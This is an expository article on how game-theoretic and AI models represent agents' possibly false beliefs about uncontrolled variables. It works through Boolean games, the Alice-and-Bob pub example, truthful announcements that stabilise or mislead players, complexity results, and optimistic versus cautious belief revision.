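# How formal models represent an agent's possibly false beliefs about variables it cannot control

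## What it means to have a belief about a variable one cannot control

In game theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses among actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm, or a computer program. How well a choice turns out usually depends on conditions the agent does not control. Other agents determine some of these conditions. The rest do not depend on what anyone involved does, and the agent often has to act before it can find out whether they hold. For example, a driver who takes the road over the hills without knowing whether the pass is open is acting on a belief about the pass, and that belief may be false.

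A formal model of such an agent needs a mathematical object to represent the agent's belief. Logicians, game theorists and AI researchers have proposed many, including a single assumed value for each unknown fact, a logical formula, a set of possibilities, a probability distribution, and more elaborate structures. An object that can represent a driver who is simply mistaken about the pass may be unable to represent one who has no idea, and the richer objects tend to need more memory and computation.

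### Boolean games

Such objects are easiest to compare in a world where every fact is either true or false. A propositional variable stands for one fact. A valuation assigns true or false to every variable in a given set, so a set of k variables has 2^k valuations. Formulas combine variables with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if and only if" (↔). For instance, the formula p ↔ q is true exactly when p and q have the same value. A valuation satisfies a formula if the formula is true under that valuation.

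In a Boolean game, each player controls some of the variables and has a formula as a goal. All players choose values for their own variables at once, without seeing the others' choices, and the resulting combination is the outcome. The game is strategic because a player's goal may contain variables that other players control. *Dependencies between players in Boolean games* (Bonzon, Lagasquie-Schiex and Lang, 2008) gives the example of three friends invited to a party. Let a, b and c mean that the first, second and third friend goes. The first wants to go (a), the second wants to go if and only if the first does (a ↔ b), and the third wants to be there with the second and without the first (¬a ∧ b ∧ c).

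Game theorists look in such games for a pure Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player would gain by changing its own choice alone. The party has two. The first and second friends go, and the third, whose goal is by then out of reach, may do either. Other games have none. In Matching Pennies two players each show one side of a coin; one wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ. With p and q for "heads", the goals are p ↔ q and ¬(p ↔ q), and in every outcome the loser would rather have turned the coin over. (John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may choose at random, but most work on Boolean games keeps to definite choices.)

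Ianovski (2016), in *Complexity of mixed equilibria in Boolean games*, traces the definition of Boolean games to 2001, when Harrenstein, van der Hoek, Meyer and Witteveen introduced them as trees of moves for two opposed players. At each branching point, one player performs an action or refrains from it, and every branch ends in a win for one side. Harrenstein et al. also showed how to turn such a tree into a formula. In 2006, Bonzon, Lagasquie-Schiex and colleagues, in *Boolean games revisited*, kept only the formula and allowed any number of players, whose goals need not conflict.

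Formulas, one per player, can describe a game in much less space than the usual table, which lists every player's payoff in every outcome. For n players with two options each, the table has n × 2^n entries, or about 21 million for twenty players, while twenty formulas may fit on a page. The saving depends on the game having some logical structure. Ianovski points out that a game without any may need formulas longer than the table.

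Boolean goals are also limiting, because a goal either holds or fails, so a player can distinguish only two grades of outcome. Ianovski concludes that the Prisoner's Dilemma has no Boolean form, since each prisoner must distinguish at least three grades. Bonzon and colleagues offer a Boolean version, but in it everyone goes free if everyone denounces everyone else, which removes most of the dilemma. Later authors allowed finer preferences by attaching costs to actions. A player then prefers any outcome that achieves its goal to any that does not, and if two outcomes both achieve the goal or both fail to, it prefers the one with the lower cost.

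In both the 2001 and 2006 games, exactly one player controls each variable. The players' choices together determine whether each formula is true, so a player can be wrong only about what the others will do.

### The pub game

In *Stabilizing Boolean Games by Sharing Information*, published in *Studia Logica* as *Manipulating Games by Sharing Information* (2014), Grant, Kraus and colleagues dropped the requirement that the players together control every variable. The variables that no player controls are called environment variables, and their values come from outside the game. The actual valuation, written v_E, gives their real values.

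A player therefore faces three kinds of variable: its own, those of other players, and environment variables. It controls only its own, and it must reason differently about the other two. Another player has a goal and costs, from which one can infer what that player is likely to do. At an equilibrium, further reasoning of this kind changes nothing. No one chooses the value of an environment variable, and that value does not change in response to what the players do. A player can improve its belief about the value only through evidence or by being told by someone who knows it.

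In the article's first example, Alice and Bob each decide whether to go to the pub. Most of the representations of belief can be tried out on this example. PA means that Alice goes, PB that Bob goes, and ALB that Alice likes Bob. Alice controls PA and Bob controls PB. ALB is an environment variable, even though the liking would be Alice's, because she cannot decide for the evening whom to like. Going to the pub costs each of them 10, the price of a couple of drinks, and staying at home costs nothing.

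| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | PA | PB |
| Goal | ¬(PA ↔ PB) | ALB ∧ (PB ↔ PA) |
| Belief about ALB | false | true |
| Actual value of ALB | false | false |

Alice wants to be where Bob is not. Bob wants Alice to like him and wants them both to make the same choice. Alice does not like Bob and knows it, but Bob believes she does. Without the costs and the variable ALB (whether Alice likes Bob), the game is Matching Pennies.

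The formulas hold in slightly more cases than the story suggests. In the story, Bob wants to be in the pub if Alice likes him and is there, but his formula also holds if she likes him and both are at home. The 2011 conference version, *Manipulating Boolean Games Through Communication* by Grant, Kraus and colleagues, first gives Bob's goal with PB ∧ PA, which requires both to be in the pub, and a page later with the ↔ used in the journal article, which is the version to keep in mind.

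Suppose that both of them go. Bob's goal fails under the actual valuation, because ALB is false. But Bob does not know the actual valuation, so he evaluates his goal using his own belief, under which it holds. Grant and colleagues have each player judge outcomes this way, by what they call subjective utility.

A function β_i represents player i's belief by giving each environment variable the one value that the player assumes, so β_B(ALB) is true and β_A(ALB) is false. This is called a belief function, but the term has a different meaning in evidence theory, which goes back to Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. There, a belief function is a measure derived from weights on sets of valuations, and it returns a number between 0 and 1 rather than "true" or "false". A reader can keep the two apart by calling the second a Dempster–Shafer function and using "belief function" only for β_i.

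### Error, ignorance and degree

Bob is in error because he has a false belief about whether Alice likes him. If he had no opinion on the matter, he would be ignorant. If he thought it fairly likely that she likes him and was ready to bet on it at suitable odds, he would have a degree of belief. People can be in any of these three states, but a formal model may be able to represent only one of them, and the single variable ALB is enough to show this.

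β_B must return either true or false for ALB. If it returns true, Bob is wrong, and the model can represent his error. But β_B cannot represent Bob having no idea whether ALB is true, or thinking that it is probably true.

Now let Bob's belief be the set of valuations he has not ruled out, his possible worlds. ALB alone has two valuations. If Bob's set contains both, he is ignorant, believing neither that Alice likes him nor that she does not. Grant and colleagues sketch this option towards the end of their article, but they require the set always to contain the actual valuation. Since ALB is in fact false, Bob's set must then contain either "false" alone or both valuations. He either knows the truth or is unsure of it, so the model can no longer represent the deluded Bob of the original story. Without this requirement, Bob's set could contain only "true", and he would be exactly as wrong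 as before. In either case, the set does not show which possibility he thinks more likely.

Finally, suppose Bob assigns ALB a probability strictly between 0 and 1. This can express fine differences in degree of belief. If believing something means being certain of it, Bob never believes anything false about ALB, because he is never certain. A probability of 0.9 for something untrue is a bad forecast, but it does not rule out the truth. (If 0.9 is enough for belief, Bob's belief is false, but where to put the threshold is a further choice that the probability does not determine.) Ignorance is harder to represent. The obvious candidate is a probability of one half, but Bob might also arrive at one half after weighing a good deal of evidence that happens to balance, so the same number would represent both cases. Many people have found this unsatisfactory, and it is one motive for Dempster–Shafer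 functions.

Grant and colleagues knowingly chose the simplest of these options. In the conference version, they name sets of valuations and probability distributions as richer models and defend β_i as "conveniently simple".

### What a richer representation costs

One way to compare representations is by which beliefs each can express. The differences grow quickly as variables are added. With two environment variables p and q, there are four belief functions and fifteen non-empty sets of valuations. One of those sets represents the beliefs of an agent who has learnt that at least one of p and q is true, but not which, and no belief function can represent them.

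Representations of belief also differ in how much storage and computation they need. For twenty environment variables, a belief function takes twenty bits. A set of valuations, written out in full, takes a yes or no for each of 1,048,576 valuations, and a probability distribution takes nearly as many numbers, though there are often shorter ways to write either if the belief has some structure. To evaluate its goal with a belief function β_i, the player fills in the assumed values and reads off the answer. With a set, it may have to look at every valuation in the set, and with probabilities, it has to add up the weights of the valuations that satisfy the goal. Updating the belief on new information also takes computation, as does finding a stable outcome, whether the player or an analyst does it.

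A model should also show how a false belief can lead an agent to choose badly for as long as the agent holds it. It also matters what the agent can do on learning the truth, for example from an informed outsider's announcement. An agent with a belief function can replace the wrong value with the right one, but an agent who updates by removing valuations from a list may end up with an empty list if the true valuation was never on it. Grant and colleagues avoid this with the same condition that rules out false beliefs in their model.

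To state costs precisely, researchers sort problems into complexity classes. A few of these recur throughout the literature on belief in games.

| Class | What belongs to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time: the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length | Does this valuation satisfy this formula? |
| NP | Yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time | Does any valuation satisfy this formula? |
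| coNP | The same, with a short proof for every "no" | Does every valuation satisfy this formula? |
| Σ2p, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy | Problems that would be in NP if the checking algorithm could get instant answers to NP problems | Can a player choose so that its goal holds whatever the others do? |
| PP | Yes-or-no problems that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm answers correctly with a probability above one half | Do more than half of all valuations satisfy this formula? |
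| #P | Counting problems: how many short proofs of "yes" are there? | How many valuations satisfy this formula? |

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it efficiently, so no problem in the class is harder. The classes PP and #P are relevant to probabilities because computing a probability can amount to counting. If all valuations of the environment variables are equally likely, the probability that a goal holds is the number of valuations that satisfy it divided by the total number of valuations.

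Nobody has proved that these classes differ in difficulty. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that whether P equals NP is still open, and he notes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that whether polynomial time suffices for #P is open too. Counting is known to be at least as powerful as the rest of the table, because Seinosuke Toda proved that an algorithm with unrestricted access to #P answers could solve every Σ2p problem in polynomial time.

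Finding a stable outcome is hard even without beliefs. Bonzon and colleagues proved that deciding whether a Boolean game has a pure Nash equilibrium is Σ2p-complete, even with only two players whose goals are exactly opposed. They attribute this to two separate difficulties, finding a promising outcome and checking that no player could do better by deviating. If every goal is in disjunctive normal form (an "or" of plain "and"s), the check becomes easy and the problem drops to NP-complete. The players in these games together control every variable, so they can be mistaken only about each other. Deciding the same question is at least as hard in a model that also has environment variables, so a representation of belief should be judged by how much difficulty it adds.

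## One assumed value per variable: the Boolean games of Grant, Kraus, Wooldridge and Zuckerman

Belief functions add no difficulty of this kind, at least as measured by complexity class. This is because of how Grant and colleagues define the game. Their definition lists 3n + 4 items for n players, or ten for the two-player pub game. Four items occur once: the set of players, the set of variables, a cost function c and the actual valuation v_E. Each player i adds the set of variables it controls, its goal γ_i and its belief function β_i. No two players control the same variable.

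### Payoffs as the players see them

An outcome does not assign values to the environment variables, so it does not by itself determine whether a goal holds. Player i achieves its goal if the goal holds when those variables take their actual values, given by v_E, and believes it achieves its goal if the goal holds when they take the values given by β_i.

Setting a variable to true may cost something, while setting it to false is free. The idea is that a variable stands for an action, which a player either performs or omits. Write c_i for the total cost of player i's choice and μ_i for the most that i could spend, which is the cost of setting all its variables to true. The player's subjective utility is then

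- 1 + μ_i − c_i, if γ_i holds when β_i supplies the environment variables;
- −c_i, otherwise.

The term 1 + μ_i ensures that a player always prefers achieving its goal to failing, whatever the costs. A player that achieves its goal in the most expensive way possible still gets 1, while one that fails without spending anything gets 0. Only the order of these numbers matters, so an outcome worth 11 to Alice is better for her than one worth 1, but not eleven times as good.

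An outcome is Nash stable if no player can raise its subjective utility by changing its choice while the others keep theirs. This is the same as a pure Nash equilibrium, except that each player evaluates outcomes using its own β_i, so an outcome can be stable even if two players' assumptions contradict each other.

### The pub game, outcome by outcome

Alice and Bob each control one variable. Going to the pub costs 10, so μ is 10 for both. Each gets 11 for achieving the goal at home, 1 for achieving it at the pub, 0 for failing at home and −10 for failing at the pub. Bob believes that Alice likes him, which gives the following table.

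| Alice | Bob | Alice's utility | Bob's utility, as he sees it | Who would rather change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| home | home | 0 | 11 | Alice, who would get 1 at the pub |
| pub | home | 1 | 0 | Bob, who expects 1 at the pub |
| pub | pub | −10 | 1 | Alice, who would get 11 at home |
| home | pub | 11 | −10 | Bob, who expects 11 at home |

In every row, at least one player wants to change their choice, so the game has no Nash stable outcome. Each change leads to the next row, and the change in the last row leads back to the first. When both are at the pub, Bob expects a utility of 1, but the same formula gives −10 with the true value of ALB.

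Substituting Bob's belief that ALB is true into his goal, ALB ∧ (PB ↔ PA), reduces it to PB ↔ PA. Bob therefore plays like someone who only wants to do whatever Alice does and does not care whether she likes him. The same substitution works for every player in every game of this type. It produces an ordinary Boolean game with costs and without environment variables, whose pure equilibria are the Nash stable outcomes of the original game. An observer who sees only the choices therefore cannot tell a mistaken player from a player with a different goal. The two can be told apart when they learn whether ALB is true, because this matters to Bob but not to a player who only wants to match Alice.

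### Announcements

The principal, an outside party who knows v_E, can give players such news. In a uniform announcement, the principal picks a non-empty set α of environment variables and reveals their true values to everyone. In a nonuniform announcement, the principal picks a set α(i) for each player i, so different players may learn the values of different variables. The principal may withhold a variable's value but may not lie about it.

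A player who hears an announcement replaces its old values for the announced variables with the new ones. The updated belief β_i ⊕ α gives a variable p the value v_E(p) if the announcement covers p, and leaves it at β_i(p) if not. Hearing two announcements, in either order, has the same effect as hearing one that covers all their variables. An announcement never makes a player wrong about an individual variable it was right about, and a player who has heard about every variable has v_E as its belief.

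The pub game has only one environment variable, so the principal, whom Grant and colleagues cast as a friend of Alice's, can reveal only its value. The friend can tell Bob alone or both players, with the same effect, because Alice already knows it. Bob then takes ALB to be false, and his goal fails in all four outcomes. He gets 0 at home and −10 at the pub, whatever Alice does, so he stays at home. Alice then gets 0 at home and 1 at the pub, so she goes out. This is the only Nash stable outcome.

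In other games, a false belief can leave players in stable outcomes where they miss their goals. A referee for the journal suggested an example in which all actions are free. Player 1 controls p and has the goal p ∨ r, player 2 controls q and has the goal p ∧ q, and both wrongly believe that the environment variable r is true. Player 1 therefore believes it will achieve its goal whichever value it gives p. Every outcome except "p true, q false" is stable, and in the two stable outcomes with p false, both players miss their goals while player 1 believes it has achieved its own. Once the principal reveals that r is false, player 1 has to set p to true and player 2 then sets q to true, which is now the only stable outcome and achieves both goals.

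### Finding an announcement that works

With m environment variables, there are 2^m − 1 uniform announcements, which is more than a million for twenty variables. Grant and colleagues prove that deciding whether any of them stabilises a given game is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even if all actions are free. Deciding whether an ordinary Boolean game has a pure equilibrium is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

The upper bound comes from an algorithm that guesses an announcement and an outcome together, overwrites the beliefs, and checks that the outcome is stable. The check is in coNP because naming one player and a choice that player would prefer is enough to prove an outcome unstable. It is no easier in general, since Dunne and Wooldridge state in *Towards Tractable Boolean Games* that the same check is coNP-complete for ordinary Boolean games. Finding an equilibrium in an ordinary game already takes a guess followed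 by such a check, and the announcement only adds m bits to the guess.

For the other direction, take any ordinary Boolean game and add an environment variable z that appears in no goal. Let z be true, and let every agent believe it is true. The only possible announcement is that z is true, which changes no one's beliefs. The new game can therefore be made stable exactly when the original game has an equilibrium. An algorithm that decides whether an announcement can make a game stable would thus also decide whether an ordinary Boolean game has an equilibrium.

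Bonzon and colleagues found that the problem is easier when goals are in disjunctive normal form. This also holds here, because a formula in that form stays in it when some of its variables are given values. The problem's complexity then drops to NP.

A principal may also want the smallest announcement that stabilises the game. With a solver for Σ2p problems, the principal can find the smallest size by binary search, which takes about five queries for twenty variables. The principal then goes through the variables one at a time, using the solver to check whether some stabilising announcement of that size contains the current variable and all those chosen so far, and chooses the variable if one does. This takes at most twenty more queries.

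Grant and colleagues define two other aims. The principal may try to maximise the number of goals that players achieve in the worst stable outcome, or to make every stable outcome satisfy the principal's own formula. Both aims are evaluated under v_E, so a player who only believes it has achieved its goal is not counted as having achieved it.

### Breaking cycles of dependence

The principal can look at who depends on whom instead of searching through all announcements. Player i depends on player j if, in some circumstance, a change in j's choice alone would alter i's subjective utility. An arrow from i to j represents this dependence. Bonzon and colleagues proved that a game has a pure equilibrium whenever the arrows form no cycle, ignoring arrows from a player to itself. In that case, at least one player depends on nobody else and can make its best choice. A player who depends only on that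 one can choose next, and so on until everyone has chosen. In the party example from the same article, the first friend chooses, then the second, then the third.

A game without an equilibrium must contain a cycle, but a game with a cycle may still have an equilibrium, as when two players who depend on each other have the same goal. In the pub game, Alice and Bob depend on each other, and the announcement removes the arrow from Bob to Alice.

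Grant and colleagues use the term "settling" for what happened to Bob's goal. An announcement settles a player's goal if the goal becomes certain or impossible once the player fills in its updated beliefs. The player can then only save costs, so its arrows to other players disappear. Suppose that removing a single arrow would leave the graph without cycles. If the principal can settle the goal of the player where that arrow starts, it can stabilise the game by informing that player alone. It should tell the other players nothing, because the same information might create new arrows for them.

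Bob stops depending on Alice because he gives up hope. The reverse can also happen. Grant and colleagues give an example using only formulas, which can be pictured as three houses in a ring. Each household wants light on its path, which can come from its own lamp, the next house's lamp or a street lamp at its gate. Running a lamp costs 1. All three street lamps work, but everyone believes that none do.

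Each household then wants its own lamp on exactly when the next house's lamp is off, but three households in a ring can't all get what they want. If household 1's lamp is on, household 3 keeps its lamp off, so household 2 turns its lamp on, and household 1 would then prefer to turn its own off. If household 1's lamp is off, the same reasoning shows that it would prefer to turn it on.

Announcing that one street lamp works, say the one at house 1, is enough for stability. Household 1 switches its own lamp off for good, household 3 switches its lamp on, household 2 gets light from house 3, and nobody wants to change. But household 3 is paying for a lamp next to a street lamp that works. If the principal had announced all three street lamps, everyone would have had free light. The smallest stabilising announcement therefore leaves a costly error in place, and counting achieved goals would not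 reveal it, because all three households have light in either case.

Using the recipe requires finding the arrows, and testing whether one player depends on another is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because two outcomes that differ only in the second player's choice and give the first player different utilities are a short proof of dependence. It is NP-hard by reduction from satisfiability. Given a formula φ, let player 1 control all its variables and have the goal φ ∧ z, where z is a new variable controlled by player 2. If some valuation satisfies φ, then z can decide whether player 1 succeeds. If none does, player 1 fails regardless of z. So player 1 depends on player 2 exactly when φ is satisfiable.

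The test is easy if every goal is a conjunction of variables and negated variables, such as PA ∧ ¬PB. Grant and colleagues state that player i then depends on player j exactly if i's goal mentions a variable that j controls. This needs a small correction, because i's beliefs may already make the goal false. Suppose Bob's goal is ALB ∧ PA and he believes ALB is false. The goal mentions Alice's variable PA, but nothing Alice does can change his utility. The test must therefore fill in the beliefs first and disregard goals they make false, which is quick enough to keep it polynomial.

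### A second truth that undoes the first

Grant and colleagues use a variant of the pub game to show that more truth does not always help the principal. The variant has two environment variables, r, which is false, and s, which is true. Agent 1 controls p and has the goal (r ∨ s) ∧ (p ↔ q). Agent 2 controls q and has the goal ¬(p ↔ q). Setting p or q to true costs 1. Agent 2 is right about both environment variables, while agent 1 wrongly believes that r is true and s is false.

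Agent 1 is still right that r ∨ s is true, although it is wrong about which of the two variables is true. Since it believes r ∨ s, its goal reduces to p ↔ q, and each agent keeps changing its choice in response to the other's, as Alice and Bob did.

Now the principal announces that r is false. Agent 1 still believes that s is false, so it concludes that r ∨ s is false and its goal is impossible. It sets p to false to save the cost. Agent 2 sets q to true and achieves its goal, and this outcome is stable. If the principal then announces that s is true, agent 1 believes r ∨ s again and resumes pursuing its goal.

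| Variables announced | Agent 1 on r | Agent 1 on s | Agent 1 on r ∨ s | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | true (wrong) | false (wrong) | true (right) | none |
| r | false (right) | false (wrong) | false (wrong) | p false, q true |
| r and s | false (right) | true (right) | true (right) | none |

Agent 1 is wrong about two variables at first, one after the first announcement and none after the second. It starts out correctly believing r ∨ s, the only statement about the environment that matters to its goal. The first announcement, although true, makes the agent believe that r ∨ s is false, and the second corrects this.

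The stability depends on that error. With q true, agent 1 could achieve its goal by setting p to true, and would then get 1 instead of 0, but it does not try because it believes it would fail. Announcing s alone does not help the principal either, since agent 1 would then believe both r and s, and therefore r ∨ s. Of the three possible announcements, only the one that leaves agent 1 mistaken about r ∨ s stabilises the game.

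This conflicts with a remark later in the journal article, where Grant and colleagues write that a principal who may announce only the values of variables can hide information from an agent but "cannot mislead an agent". That is correct for single variables, because overwriting never replaces a true value with a false one, but their own example shows that it is incorrect for statements that combine variables.

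Suppose agent 1 had learnt from a good source that at least one of r and s was true. On hearing that r was false, a sensible agent would conclude that s was true. The trouble is that β_1 holds only one value for each variable, so it cannot record that fact. Once the value of r changes, nothing remains from which agent 1 could infer s.

A manipulator can profit from telling the truth selectively, even if the victim never comes to believe anything false. In *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games*, Artemov and Prud'homme (2026) describe a player A who moves first and does not trust B to be rational, so A picks the branch with the better guaranteed payoff. Depending on B's reply, A gets 0 or 2 by going left and 1 or 3 by going right. A goes right because that guarantees at least 1. B then makes the reply that suits B best, which gives A 3 and B 2.

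Now suppose B truthfully commits in advance to the reply that gives A 2 if A goes left. The guarantee on the left rises from 0 to 2, so A goes left and gets 2, while B gets 3. A has learnt something true and improved its guarantee from 1 to 2, but it ends up with less than it would have without the commitment. The information concerns B's own future move rather than an environment variable, and it removes a possibility that A had been taking into account. In the (r, s) game, agent 1 was not considering any alternatives, and the announcement changed its belief outright. Both manipulators, however, rely on withholding some information. Artemov and Prud'homme credit Jelle Gerbrandy with showing earlier that an agent can do strictly better by disclosing part of its information than by disclosing all of it.

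### What the simple model buys and what it leaves out

A belief function takes only one bit per environment variable. It lets a player evaluate its goal in time proportional to the goal's length, and an update only copies the announced values. In the conference version, Grant and colleagues describe the model as simple but still "allowing us to consider complex issues". The (r, s) game supports this, since it needs only two environment variables and two announcements.

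A belief function cannot express "one of the two", the belief that agent 1 needed in the (r, s) game. It also cannot express "I don't know", so whoever sets up the game has to invent a belief for a player who has none, and the choice can affect whether the game has a stable outcome. If Bob has no idea whether Alice likes him, the modeller must still give him a belief he doesn't hold, either "true", which gives a game with no stable outcome, or "false", which gives a game with exactly one.

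A player cannot hedge, because its beliefs cannot express "probably". If the price of an evening at the pub rises from 10 to 10,000, Bob still goes whenever Alice does. His utility for success at the pub stays at 1, because μ rises with the price, and his utility for staying at home is still 0. This is partly because players rank their goals above all costs. But if Bob allowed for the possibility of being wrong, he would also have to consider paying 10,000 for nothing, and β_B leaves out that case.

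### What the players must know about each other

Nash stability is a property of outcomes, and its definition does not explain how players reach a stable one. Ianovski claims only that players who are in an equilibrium, and know it, have no incentive to leave. As *Partial-Order Boolean Games* stresses, players in the standard format choose without knowing one another's choices, so they must predict them.

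After the announcement to Bob, he does better at home whatever Alice does, so he doesn't need to know anything about her. Alice has to know Bob's goal, his costs, that he now believes she does not like him, and that he acts sensibly on his beliefs. If she thinks he still believes she likes him, she is back in the original game, where she cannot predict what he will do.

The same holds for any game whose arrows form no cycle. Each player has to work out only the choices of the players it depends on, directly or through others. This may fail if one of those players is indifferent between two choices, as player 1 was while it wrongly believed r.

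The definition of the game doesn't include any of this knowledge. A belief function covers only environment variables, and no other part of the definition gives Alice's beliefs about Bob's beliefs. For uniform announcements, Grant and colleagues assume that the revealed values become common knowledge: everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. For nonuniform announcements, they specify only how each player's own belief changes. They leave open whether Alice knows that her friend has spoken to Bob, though her choice may depend on it.

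In van Ditmarsch and Simon's *Boolean Observation Games* (2022), a player may whisper the value of a variable to some of the others, and the rest see who is whispering to whom without hearing the message. Van Ditmarsch and Simon compare this to sealed envelopes with labels that everyone can read, such as "from player 1 to player 2: contains the truth about p". They also mention a weaker rule, under which bystanders may not even know that anyone has received a message. Alice can predict Bob under the first rule, because she sees the label and already knows what is inside, but not under the second.

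Players could instead meet repeatedly, see what the others did and adjust. Grant and colleagues hint at such a setting when they say that agents in an unstable system may waste effort because they keep changing their behaviour. Alice would then not need to know what Bob believes. But Bob would also see how his evenings turn out, and after a few evenings at the pub with Alice he would have good reason to doubt that she likes him. The model fits a single evening better than a series, because β_B changes only when the principal speaks.

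After r is announced in the (r, s) game, agent 2 can reach the stable outcome by reasoning only if it knows that agent 1 mistakenly believes s to be false. Only then can it count on agent 1 to set p to false. The announcement makes the value of r common knowledge, but it does not reveal agent 1's belief about s. Agent 2 correctly believes that s is true, so if it assumes that agent 1 agrees, it will expect agent 1 to keep trying to match and will have no way to predict p.

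## Beliefs as logical formulas that later truths can contradict

In the (r, s) game, agent 1 needed to believe that r or s was true without having a belief about which one, which a belief function cannot express. Later in the same article, Grant and colleagues let an agent believe any formula over the environment variables and let the principal announce any true formula.

When beliefs are logical formulas, an agent can be wrong and ignorant at the same time. If it believes only p ∨ q, and both variables are in fact false, its belief is wrong, and it has no opinion on p or q individually. Bob can believe that Alice likes him, believe that she does not, or believe neither. He cannot think it fairly likely that she likes him, because formulas do not express degrees of belief.

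Beliefs are harder to update when they are formulas rather than values of variables. If the agent stores values and a principal reveals one, the agent knows which entry to overwrite. But if it believes both p and q and is told that they are not both true, it has to give up at least one of them, and logic alone does not determine which.

### A standard form for beliefs

Grant and colleagues first put beliefs into a standard form. A clause is an "or" of variables and negated variables, such as p ∨ ¬q, and every formula is equivalent to a set of clauses that must all hold. The set is in minimal disjunctive form if no clause follows from the others and no clause would still follow from the set after losing one of its parts. For example, {p ∨ q, ¬p ∨ r} is in this form. It would no longer be if q ∨ r were added, because that clause already follows from the other two. The set {p ∨ q ∨ r, p ∨ q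 ∨ ¬r} is not in this form either, because it is equivalent to {p ∨ q}.

Converting beliefs to minimal disjunctive form discards the agent's reasons for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives an example of two people who believe that a party will support a steel subsidy (p) and that one of its MPs will vote for it (q). One person holds p and q as separate beliefs. The other believes p and that the MP will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party opposes the subsidy, the first still expects the MP to vote for it, while the second now expects her not to. In minimal disjunctive form, both people start with the same set, {p, q}, so the model cannot represent this difference.

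In the (r, s) game, Agent 1 can now store r ∨ s, but if it also believes r and ¬s, tidying deletes r ∨ s because it follows from r. When the agent then hears that r is false, it again concludes that r and s are both false.

### Optimistic and cautious updates

If an announcement is consistent with the agent's beliefs, the agent adds it and tidies up. If not, the agent looks for conflicts. A conflict is a set of beliefs that contradicts the announcement but would no longer do so if any one of its members were left out. Beliefs that belong to no conflict stay. Grant and colleagues define two ways of treating the rest:

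- In the cautious update, the agent drops every belief that belongs to a conflict.
- In the optimistic update, the agent replaces each conflict with the disjunctions of all pairs of its members. It thereby assumes that at most one belief in each conflict is false.

Suppose that p, q and r each mean that a different mountain pass is open, and that a driver believes all three. The first two announcements in the table come from the article.

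| The driver hears | Belief after the optimistic update | Belief after the cautious update |
|---|---|---|
| At least one pass is closed | Exactly one is closed (3 valuations) | At least one is closed (7 valuations) |
| p and q are not both open | Exactly one of p and q is open, and so is r (2 valuations) | p and q are not both open, and r is open (3 valuations) |
| At most one pass is open | A contradiction (no valuations) | At most one is open (4 valuations) |

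In the first row, all three beliefs form a single conflict. The optimistic driver ends up believing p ∨ q, p ∨ r and q ∨ r, which together imply that at least two passes are open. If a storm has closed all three, this driver still has false beliefs. The cautious driver believes nothing false, but no longer believes that any particular pass is open. When the announcement gives the values of individual variables and the driver has an opinion on every variable, each conflict contains just one belief, and both updates overwrite the old values with the announced ones.

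The last row shows a flaw in the optimistic update. Each pair of passes is now a conflict, so the driver again concludes that at least two are open, which contradicts the announcement. *A Revision-Based Approach to Resolving Conflicting Information* (Qi, Liu and Bell, 2012) describes a method that avoids this. If the disjunctions of pairs still contradict the new information, the agent tries disjunctions of three, then four, and so on. Here p ∨ q ∨ r is consistent with the announcement, so the driver concludes that exactly one pass is open.

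They prove that another procedure gives the same result. The agent finds the largest sets of old beliefs, by number of members, that are consistent with the announcement, and keeps what every one of those sets implies. If the announcement is that at least one pass is closed, these are the three sets of two beliefs, and the outcome matches the optimistic update. If the announcement is that at most one pass is open, they are the three single beliefs, and the agent keeps only p ∨ q ∨ r.

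### The order of true announcements

The order of announcements makes no difference with belief functions, but Grant and colleagues show that it can with formulas, even though every announcement is true. In their simplest example, the agent believes only p and hears two announcements, ¬p ∨ q and ¬p.

Let p mean that an electrician came today and q that the street lamp works. A resident wrongly believes p. The principal announces that if p is true, so is q, and the resident therefore concludes q. Simplifying the resident's beliefs gives the set {p, q}. The principal then announces that no electrician came. The resident drops p but keeps q, although p was the only reason for believing it. If the principal makes the two announcements in the opposite order, the resident first learns that p is false. The conditional then adds nothing, and the resident has no opinion on whether the lamp works.

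An agent can even stop believing a true announcement. Suppose a driver wrongly believes that the pass is closed and hears that the pass or the tunnel is open. The driver infers that the tunnel is open, then hears that if the tunnel is open, so is the pass. Together, the two announcements imply that the pass is open. But the driver's beliefs that the pass is closed and the tunnel is open jointly contradict the second announcement. After the optimistic update, the driver believes that either both are open or both are closed, and so no longer believes the first announcement. After the cautious update, the driver believes only the second announcement.

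The order of announcements does not matter if they share no variables and no chain of beliefs links them. Grant and colleagues state only the first condition. Suppose an agent believes that r is true if p is, and that r is false if q is, and the principal announces p and q, both true. If the agent hears p first, it infers r and therefore ¬q. When it then hears q, it gives up ¬q and still believes r. If it hears q first, the same reasoning leaves it believing ¬r. No single belief mentions both p and q, but the agent's two beliefs link them through r.

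### Misled by a true statement

Grant and colleagues use a disjunction to stabilise a game that no announcement of single values can stabilise. In this variant of the example with three houses in a ring, no street lamp works. Households 2 and 3 know that their own lamps do not work. Household 1 has no opinion about its lamp but has a false belief about a fourth variable, which can again be the electrician's visit.

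Announcing single values does not help, because every street lamp is broken and each household still depends on the next. But the principal can tell household 1 that either its street lamp works or no electrician came. This is true, since no electrician came. Household 1 infers that its street lamp works and leaves its own lamp off. The others then settle as they did in the original example, with only household 3's lamp on. However, household 1's path is dark, because its own lamp and the next house's lamp are off and the street lamp is broken.

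*On the Logic of Lying* (van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues, 2010) defines lying as communicating something one believes to be false, with the intention that others believe it. By this definition, the principal has not lied. A lie can deceive someone who had no false beliefs before, whereas a true announcement can lead an agent to a false belief only if the agent was already wrong about something. If all the agent's beliefs are true, they cannot contradict the announcement, so the agent only adds it to them, and whatever follows from true beliefs is true.

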